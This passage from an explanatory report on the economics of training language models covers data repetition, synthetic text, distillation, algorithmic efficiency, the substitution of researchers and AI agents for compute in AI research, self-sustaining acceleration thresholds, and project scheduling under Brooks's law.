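The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token once. A developer who runs out of text can also train on the same text several times (each pass is called an epoch). If four passes over 1.5 trillion tokens are nearly as good as 6 trillion fresh ones, as the research cited in connection with licensed text suggests, the project can keep its 30-billion-parameter model and still pay $2.8 million for pre-training. The table's alternative, a 73-billion-parameter model trained in a single pass, costs $1.7 million. Repetition is more expensive, but it may be the better choice for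 a developer with many users, since the smaller model needs less than half as much computation per token.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) points out that repeating training data has diminishing returns. This limits how strictly a developer can filter. Keeping only the best pages may leave so little text that the model has to go through it dozens of times, and the Dwarkesh Podcast reports that this works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

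OpenAI's GPT-2 suggests how wasteful it can be to train a model on the same text many times. The largest version probably trained on about 100 billion tokens in total, going over its text roughly ten times, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. In 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that matched its score on a test of common sense with fewer than 30 billion tokens. But he also used better text and a better ratio of text to parameters, so repetition accounts for only part of the difference. The figures for GPT-2 are also uncertain.

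### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text, such as by turning a forum thread into an encyclopaedia article. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested this with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text. Models trained on mixtures that included textbook-style material written from scratch by a model showed signs of model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when models learn from the output of other models.

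*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* criticizes this and similar studies for leaving out the computation needed to generate the text. For the invented project, the omission matters little if the generator is small. Under the assumptions behind the 92-cent price, a generator with 8 billion parameters produces a million tokens for 25 cents, and training on them costs another 46 cents. Rewriting a third of the text would make pre-training about 18% more expensive, which even a twofold speed-up would more than offset.

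A generator with 123 billion parameters, the size used in one study of synthetic mathematics text, produces a million tokens for $3.77. Using it to rewrite a third of the training text would almost quadruple the cost of pre-training. The extra money would probably be wasted, because *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that generators much larger than 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. In the mathematics study, the benefit also levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

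It is uncertain whether the speed-up holds for a model with 30 billion parameters, ten times as large as the largest in the experiments. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports an encouraging result: models with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from synthetic text than models with 300 million. This would make synthetic text and model size complements. But the experiment used only 200 million tokens of real text, a much more severe shortage than most developers face.

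Nobody has settled why rewriting helps. The generator may add knowledge missing from the original text. If so, the benefit depends on having a generator that knows more than the new model would learn by itself, and a frontier developer may not have one. Alternatively, models may learn too little from a single version of a text, in which case even the leading developer can benefit. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) starts from this second explanation and generates synthetic text grounded in a limited collection of human-written text, taking account of the model being trained.

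### Learning from a stronger model

Training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) can save more computation than rewriting. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, is an early example. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training computation.

The 3% leaves out the cost of training the teacher. A developer who trains a teacher only to distil it once pays 103% of that cost in total. Distillation saves money on training if the teacher already exists, if another company paid for it, or if the developer distils it into many smaller models.

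Distillation also has a limit. Epoch AI points out that it makes existing capabilities cheaper but doesn't let developers reach higher ones with the largest computing budget they have used so far. This doesn't hold back the invented project, since much stronger models already exist, although their owners' terms may forbid distilling them.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Better methods can also replace computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given capability level. A new method that reaches the same level with half the computation therefore doubles efficiency.

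One way to measure progress is to compare how much computation older and newer released models needed to reach the same test scores. By most such estimates, efficiency grows several-fold a year, but Epoch AI found error bars ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

Comparing only a few models can produce absurd estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Estimates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year and argues that they concern different things, since two are about training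 and the third is about the cost of running a model.

Tests can also exaggerate progress. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, notes that developers of newer models such as Qwen3 chose much of the training text to help with the kinds of questions found in tests, while the older Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Newer models therefore look more efficient on those tests than they would on a random sample of the web.

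A budget depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency gains it uses. If the invented project waited a year, its pre-training cost would fall from $2.8 million to $1.9 million with a 1.5-fold gain, and to $0.3 million with a tenfold gain. A forecast should therefore use a range of efficiency gains.

### The 700-fold fall in training time

Small competitions give cleaner evidence because the task stays the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. Most of the gain came from published techniques. Importing them made training about 6.7 times faster, adapting them multiplied that by another 3, and new inventions by only 1.6.

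Cunningham and colleagues state that the training time needed to match the original GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Their source is probably an analysis, cited by METR, that found a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware. But that speed-up includes software changes that let chips do more operations per second, such as the use of 16-bit numbers. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or about 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

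Another analysis that METR cites found that the cost fell only about 75-fold. Karpathy's figures point to a similar number. As quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 at $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 590-fold fall. Part of this is due to cheaper hardware. Google's TPU v3 chips, which OpenAI used, gave 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, while an H100 gives 989 trillion for about $3. That is about 6.3 times as much computation per dollar, which leaves a 94-fold gain from better methods and data. (*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the hardware gain at about 11-fold, but it uses the H100's advertised speed, which is double the one used here.)

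Some of the difference between 700 and 94 may arise because speedrun participants tune their methods for one small model and one particular loss. Anyone applying such a figure to another project should check whether it refers to time, operations or money, and whether it includes gains from better chips.

### Ideas that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency depends heavily on the size of the run, whereas all the figures above apply one number to runs of every size. They trained small models with individual improvements added or removed, and most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying them. A budget that multiplies the savings reported in separate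 papers will therefore underestimate the computation needed.

The most important improvement was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. To reach a more demanding target loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computation as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage.

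A change in how developers divided computation between parameters and text multiplied the gain by a further 3.7. Earlier advice had put too much into parameters, which wasted more computation as budgets grew. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of 2.6 at every size. Together these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with less than 100-fold for small runs.

The 3,360 figure is much less certain than the small-run results. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), allowed for improvements that grow with scale and found their effect negligible. But it relied on published results for different models, which makes such an effect harder to detect than in a controlled experiment.

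Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment tested the effect of better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. It combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given test score 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer can benefit from better text without changing the design. The result may not hold for large models, which have more capacity for low-quality text and benefit more from designs that keep a large training run stable.

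### When ideas and computing power are complements

If an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every size, ideas and computing power are easy to substitute. Cunningham and colleagues write this case as

capability = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. (This A is unrelated to the A in the scaling law.) Doubling either one doubles capability. For the opposite extreme, in which new algorithms work only at large scale, they suggest

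capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because there is not enough computation to use the better algorithms. Doubling T alone raises capability to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Many improvements help at every size, but the transformer, the most valuable one in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, helped large runs most. Cunningham and colleagues add that this may partly be because researchers, whose computing budgets were growing every year, had good reason to look for methods that work well at scale. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might find more methods that save computation at a fixed size.

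New ideas are more expensive for a developer to test because their benefits can depend on scale. A trial with 1% of the invented project's pre-training computation costs $28,000, but it may not reveal an improvement that appears only in the full run, or it may show one that disappears at larger scale. A trial with 10% is more reliable but costs $280,000. Testing each idea at two or three small sizes is a sensible compromise because it shows whether the benefit grows or shrinks with scale.

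### Choosing the target quality

The target loss has a large effect on cost. With the refitted Chinchilla values and the best mix of parameters and text, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 49 times as much computation. For the invented project, this would raise the cheapest plan's cost from $1.7 million to about $82 million. Halving it again would raise the total to $4 billion.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied the same problem for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task. They used fine-tuning experiments to fit a production function relating performance to data, training steps and model size. Each input had diminishing returns, so going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy.

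A company can avoid that expense by letting people handle the cases the model gets wrong. Li and colleagues applied their cost model to 420 visual work tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work had to be. Automating part of a task was often cheaper than automating all or none of it. For individual firms, automation was worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay for such work. That percentage rises sharply if one provider serves the whole economy, because many users then split the cost of the extra accuracy.

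## Trading researchers for computing power

Developers find better algorithms and training text by running experiments, which take both researchers and chips. A team short of chips could spend more time thinking and run only the most promising experiments, while one with too few researchers could test more ideas and keep those that work. The extent to which researchers and chips can replace each other affects the budget for any new model. It matters even more for forecasts of AI progress, because AI agents now do some of the thinking and a developer can run a great many of them.

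### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. (An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself.) Their formula is:

research effort = (g × K^p + (1 − g) × L^p)^(1/p), with p = (s − 1)/s

K is the computing power for experiments and L is the researchers' labour. The weight g, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of computing power, and s is the elasticity of substitution. When s is 1, the formula becomes K^g × L^(1 − g). Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort.

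Suppose the inputs have equal weights (g = 0.5) and both start at 1, and the developer then gets ten times the labour but no extra computing power. At an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8. More labour shrinks only the 0.5/10 term, so effort can never rise above 2. At an elasticity of 2.58, p is 0.61 and effort rises to 4.6, and adding more labour would keep raising it without limit. The next table gives research effort for other amounts of labour, with computing power still fixed.

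| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

The elasticity makes little difference to small changes. With 10% more staff, research effort rises by about 5% in all three rows. The elasticity matters when a developer wants to replace a large part of one input. Suppose the invented project spends $8 million each on staff and experiments, and wants to halve its spending on experiments without losing research effort. At an elasticity of 2.58, it needs 62% more staff, so it pays $5 million to save $4 million. At an elasticity of 0.5, it can't make up for the lost experiments by hiring any number of researchers.

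Extra research effort also speeds up progress less than proportionally, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu model this parallelisation penalty by raising research effort to an exponent of at most 1. They have not yet estimated the exponent, but if it were 0.5, ten times the labour would speed up progress only 1.3 times at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 2.1 times at 2.58. The penalty applies to chips too, so doubling both inputs would speed up progress only 1.4 times.

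### How four developers responded to prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how developers' purchases changed with prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to chips and a company responds by using far more chips per researcher, it can presumably replace one with the other. An elasticity of 2.58 means that when the ratio of wages to chip prices rises by 1%, computing power per researcher rises by about 2.58%.

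The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did not yet contribute to research labour in this period, though they consider 2024 a borderline case.

One of the two models, the compute model, measures experiments in FLOP. It gives an elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make them good substitutes.

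The experiments model instead measures how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu reason that as the largest models grow, experiments have to grow with them to be informative. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

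The two models disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of an experiment rose. For example, if a FLOP becomes half as expensive while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Over the period, developers spent a growing share of their money on computing power. If computing power is measured in FLOP, this is what companies do when an input gets cheaper and they can substitute it for another. But the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, so measuring computing power in experiments suggests that developers couldn't do without it.

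### Weak points in the data

The least reliable number is the computing power used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they divided the computing power used to train each company's models by three. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. It implies that final training runs used three-quarters of R&D computing power, but later estimates for three companies, including OpenAI in 2024, put the share below a quarter.

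This error would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, because they depend only on changes. But if experiments took a growing share of computing power, computing power per researcher grew faster than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and the estimate of 2.58 is too low.

The experiments model has a more serious problem. With a fixed ratio of one to three, every company has the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the model contains no information about how that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is little reassurance, because they calculated the quantity to be explained partly from training computation, which they then used to explain it.

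The other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include sales and office staff, many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. The years listed for the four companies add up to 25 observations rather than 27.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, changed little, giving estimates of 2.30 for the compute model and −0.01 for the experiments model. Starting in 2020 lowered the compute model's estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating chip prices differently lowered the compute model's estimate to 0.89. That is below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, though Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar.

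A value of 0.89 gives results much closer to the middle row of the table than to the top one. With equal weights, ten times the labour would raise research effort 2.9 times, and no amount of extra labour could raise it more than about 300 times. A compute bottleneck that loose would hardly affect a developer's plans for the next few years.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The best argument that labour can replace computing power is that researchers can learn more from each FLOP. They can discard weak ideas before testing them and design small trials whose results carry over to large models. If a trial with a thousandth of the computation is as informative as a full run, the same computing budget allows a thousand experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu treat this gain as fixed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, however, Chan, Winter and colleagues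 (2026) note that developers already extrapolate from very small runs and that more research could plausibly make them better at it. Labour would then increase the number of useful experiments as well as improve the choice among them.

The best argument against substituting researchers for computing power is that some improvements, like the transformer, show their full value only at scale. If the largest runs keep growing, the trials needed to find the next such improvement will grow too, and extra thinking cannot replace those trials.

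Whitfill and Wu offer a statistical argument for the experiments model. If FLOP were the right measure, adding training computation to the regression should not change the estimate, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. The argument would be more convincing if they had measured computing power for experiments separately instead of deriving it from training computation.

How far researchers can substitute for computing power probably depends on the kind of research. A team comparing text filters can learn a lot from small models, so an extra researcher may save it many chip-hours. A team looking for the cause of instability in large runs has to produce the instability first. The $400,000 yearly cost of an engineer would pay for 14 trials that each use 1% of the invented project's pre-training computation, but only one that uses 10%.

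Cunningham and colleagues suggest better ways to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. Developers could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. More cheaply, they could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the labour, twice the computing power, or twice both. However, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 1.47 if it is 2.58, and few managers can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the two cases better.

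### AI agents as research staff

An AI agent that does a researcher's work turns inference compute into labour. Whitfill and Wu write this as:

labour = human researchers + (algorithmic efficiency × inference compute) ÷ c

Here c is the effective computing power needed to run one AI researcher. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so a research success can add researchers without hiring people.

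The prices used for the invented project give a rough break-even point. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the $400,000 that an engineer costs would rent about 17 H100 chips around the clock for a year. An agent that does the same work is cheaper if the chips it uses and the people who check its output together cost less than the engineer.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs similar to today's, a single leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000. In AI research, a thousandfold increase in labour with no increase in experiments would multiply research effort by 330 if the elasticity of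 substitution between labour and experiments is 2.58, but would not quite double it if the elasticity is 0.5. The scenario therefore assumes that extra thinking can replace experiments, or that experiments grow as well.

Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have been at most 1% at the start, since it cannot exceed 100% now. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share itself, so outsiders cannot tell how many experiments the agents have displaced.

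AI models do some research tasks better than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

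### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company presented the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also proposed that the public should be able to track such numbers.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic found that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs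 from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. No category reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

One weakness of the estimate is that Claude was both investigator and judge. The estimate also doesn't measure speed. If agents took over 26% of the work completely and the rest took as long as before, the staff would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people still have to supervise the tasks it leads.

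Staff from the evaluation group METR looked for the effect on progress itself during eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on well-specified tasks only. The estimate falls to 1.4 when they include models from all developers. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

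Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. These findings bear on whether experiments will hold research back, but outsiders can't check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

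METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic values in the formula. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. With the pessimistic values (equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and a parallelisation exponent of 0.5), even unlimited labour could multiply the pace by only 1.4. But the formula assumes that computing power for experiments stays fixed, while Anthropic's computing budget was growing quickly. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would also fit these values.

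### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Better models speed up research, which leads to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if this loop keeps speeding up progress without any growth in chips or human staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate the strength of the loop in three steps:

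1. One more point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency if training computation stays the same.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more research effort yields about 1% more efficiency.
3. To pay for the next point, each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

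They estimate that each additional point in a model's score actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which matches a 9% gain compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

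The 9% is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and they were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that the company would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, and considers this very unlikely. The fourfold gain also applies only to people's work, and research effort depends on experiments too. If labour and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of 1, four times the labour only doubles research effort, a gain of 4% per point.

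However, an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest models. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point has probably been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, but estimates range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold. If research effort still grows threefold, the threshold is 42% at the low end of that range and 7% at the high end, where a gain of 9% would already be enough. The calculation is most useful for identifying what developers would need to measure, and is only weak evidence about whether the threshold has been reached.

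Even an acceleration that passes the threshold may be short. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computation, and AI changes one so that it needs almost none. Overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving, unless AI can improve the other part too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as code that makes inference faster, and to help less with new model designs.

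### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can become a better researcher. It can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, the research output it produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

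Efficiency is not enough because the research tasks complement one another, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, and with unlimited inference compute, research capacity can reach at most

(1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do))^2.56

times what the human staff could do alone. If AI can do 26% of the tasks, the limit is 2.2 times. At 50% it is 5.9 times, and at 90% about 370 times. (Anthropic's 26% serves only as an example here, since the company measured something slightly different.)

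The number of chips also limits how much AI can add, because a fixed number has to cover more tasks as AI becomes more capable. If the agents supply as much labour as the human staff, total capacity can't exceed twice the human level, even if AI can do almost every task.

For each of the two, Tadepalli estimates the return on research, meaning how many times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, the return counts doublings of the limit given by the formula. Both returns must be above 1. The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled every four to seven months.

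| | Return on research | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. Tadepalli ran simulations with different plausible values, and the acceleration was self-sustaining in 49% of them. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Whether the acceleration sustained itself depended mostly on the speed of efficiency gains. It never did in the 20% of simulations with the slowest gains, but it did in 85% of those in the fastest 20%.

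Other estimates of the return on efficiency research are also near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, and Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Small differences in this value matter a lot. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed in their range after AI had taken over all research work, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

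Tadepalli's 49% applies only if experiments do not become a bottleneck, because the model covers how well AI can replace human thinking and deliberately leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is well below 1, a fixed stock of chips would limit research effort no matter how efficient and capable the agents became. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then keep accelerating only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

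## Planning the schedule: why more staff do not buy proportionate time

The invented project has 20 people for a year, or 240 person-months of work. Forty people would not finish the model in six months, even though that is also 240 person-months, because some steps cannot start until others have produced a result. To estimate how much time extra staff would save, a planner first has to identify those steps.

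### Drawing the schedule

The planner lists the steps, estimates how long each takes with the available staff, and notes which other steps must finish before it can start. Assuming each step starts as soon as it can, the planner then works out the earliest possible end date for the project and the critical path, the chain of steps that leads to that date with no waiting in between. All other steps have slack, meaning that they can run late by some amount without delaying the project.

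The table does this for the invented project. The durations are assumptions, except for pre-training, where one million chip-hours on 1,024 chips take about 41 days, rounded up to a month and a half.

| Step | Months needed | Must wait for | Start and end (month) | Slack | Can more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and filter text | 4 | – | 0 to 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Prepare training software | 3 | – | 0 to 3 | 1 | Yes |
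| Gather expert examples and tasks | 6 | – | 0 to 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Choose the recipe through small experiments | 2 | Text, software | 4 to 6 | 0 | No |
| Pre-training | 1.5 | Recipe | 6 to 7.5 | 0 | No |
| Post-training | 1.5 | Pre-training, expert examples | 7.5 to 9 | 0 | No |
| Evaluate, repair and prepare the release | 3 | Post-training | 9 to 12 | 0 | Yes |

The critical path consists of the five steps without slack and takes 12 months. More staff can divide up 7 of those months, but the other 5 stay the same. With k times the original staff, the project takes:

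months = 5 + 7/k

Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 cuts the schedule from 12 months to 8.5, and increasing it to 200 cuts the schedule to 5.7. No number of people can cut it below 5 months. If everyone stays on the payroll throughout at $400,000 a year, the wage bill rises from $8 million for 20 people to $11.3 million for 40 and $38 million for 200. Going from 40 people to 200 therefore saves less than three months and adds almost $27 million in wages.

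Extra staff also have to go to the right steps, because the critical path can move. Doubling only the group that collects text would cut that step from 4 months to 2, but the project would get only 1 month shorter, because the experiments would still have to wait until the end of month 3 for the training software. Doubling the group that gathers expert examples would save no time.

### Brooks's argument

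The formula assumes that twice as many people do the divisible work twice as fast. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) explains why software teams fall short of this. Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers, a project that employed more than 1,000 people at its peak. A project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but Brooks pointed out that its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only for work that people can do without talking to each other, such as picking cotton.

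Software is different partly because tasks depend on each other. Debugging, for example, is largely sequential, since one error can hide the next. Newcomers also need training in the technology and the plan of work, which takes time from the people who know the project best. If every part of the work has to be coordinated with every other part, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who need to talk. That is 45 pairs for 10 people, 190 for 20 and 1,225 for 50. This is the worst case, since in most projects many pairs have nothing to discuss.

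Brooks also warned that planners misjudge where the time goes. His rule of thumb was a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. Under that rule, halving the coding time shortens a 12-month project by one month. Planners also tend to assume nothing will go wrong. If each of the five steps on the invented project's critical path has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

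Brooks summed up the argument in Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification. In his example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If only that quarter was underestimated, 9 person-months remain, and five people should be able to finish in the two months left. But one of the original three must spend a month training the two newcomers. The other two do 2 person-months of work in that time, which leaves five people with one month to do the remaining 7, so they miss the deadline.

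The larger team misses the deadline, but by this calculation it still finishes sooner than the original three people, who would have taken five months. Five trained people need 1.4 months for the last 7 person-months, so they finish after 4.4 months. Brooks concludes that the newcomers bring no gain because the team has to divide the work again and test for longer. That would require about 3 person-months of extra work, a figure the book does not give or defend.

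Brooks leaves a second case as an exercise, in which the whole estimate was too low and 18 person-months remain. Three people would need another six months, for a total of eight. If six newcomers join and nobody gets any work done during a month of training, the nine people then finish in two more months, for a total of five. To cancel this gain, the new division of labour and the extra testing would have to raise the remaining work from 18 person-months to 45. This arithmetic suggests that adding people would help, although Brooks was sure it would make things worse here too. A late project with more work left has more time to benefit from newcomers.

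Brooks also thought that a small team would take too long to build a very large system. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. He calculated that ten excellent programmers would still have needed ten years, even if each were seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer and easier communication made the team another seven times as productive.

Large teams can reduce the communication problem by dividing the software into modules. Fifty people split into five teams of ten, with one contact person per team, have 235 pairs who need to communicate instead of 1,225. On OS/360, every programmer received the documentation for the whole system, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should instead see only how to connect to each other's modules, not how they work inside. Brooks conceded that Parnas had been right in *The Mythical Man-Month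 After 20 Years* (1995).

### Tests of Brooks's law

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, accepts that 36 people cannot do in a month what three would do in a year, but disputes that adding people to a late project makes it later. The main reason for doubt is that nobody knows how late the project would have been without them. McConnell cites a survey in which the average business system overran its schedule by 120%. Most teams also believe they are 90% finished throughout the second half of a project. They turn down new staff because they think only three weeks are left, and six months later they wish they had said yes.

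McConnell also considers the training time in Brooks's example absurd, since three people can hardly do enough in two months for a newcomer to need a whole month to learn it. McConnell thinks adding people does eventually become harmful, but later than Brooks's law implies. He bases this argument on experience and general statistics, not on a comparison of late projects that added staff with those that did not.

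The result depends heavily on what newcomers can do at first. In the hiring costs for the invented team, a newcomer works at half speed for four months while a colleague spends a day a week helping, so the hire adds a net 0.3 of a person's output from the start. In Brooks's example, two newcomers produce nothing for a month and occupy a trainer full time, so each subtracts half a person's output during that month.

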